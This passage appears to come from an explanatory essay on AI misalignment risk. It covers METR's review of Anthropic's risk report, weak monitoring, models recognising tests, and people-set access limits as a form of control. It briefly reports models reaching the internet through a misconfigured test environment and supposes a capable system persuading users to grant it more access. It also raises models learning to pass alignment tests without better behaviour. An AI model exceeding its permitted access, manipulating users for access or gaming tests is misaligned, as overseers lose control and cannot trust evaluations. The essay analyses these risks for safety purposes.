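A review METR published in October 2026 is more reassuring, but it covers only the models Anthropic had in July. Anthropic had claimed that its models' misalignment (goals or behaviour that conflict with what people intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that Anthropic had previously called the risk "very low".

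Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

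The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication. METR says that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

The reason the risk was low matters because an effective safeguard may still work on the next model, while a model's weakness protects people only until a stronger model replaces it. AI is now speeding up the research that produces stronger models. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have more hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. If so, the main reason for METR's verdict was already weaker than it looked.

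METR's verdict is about July's models and Christiano's warning is about those of the next three years, so the two are compatible. The remaining dispute is whether people will learn to detect and correct bad goals before AI systems are competent enough to achieve them. Cotra (2026) wrote in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the models' behaviour or only taught them to do well on the tests.

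### Limits that need no explanation

Researchers understand too little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control, so Stix and colleagues recommend that people concentrate for now on what they can set directly. People decide where to use an AI system, what it can access and what it may do. An agent that repairs the online shop's refund calculation needs a copy of the code and a way to run the tests, but not customers' bank details or permission to publish its own changes. The shop's engineers can enforce these limits even if they can't explain any of the model's answers.

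Such limits cost money because an agent with fewer permissions does less work. The 2026 safety report predicts that competition will push companies towards granting agents more permissions. Stix and colleagues add that a highly capable system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access.

The limits also depend on people setting them up correctly. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.
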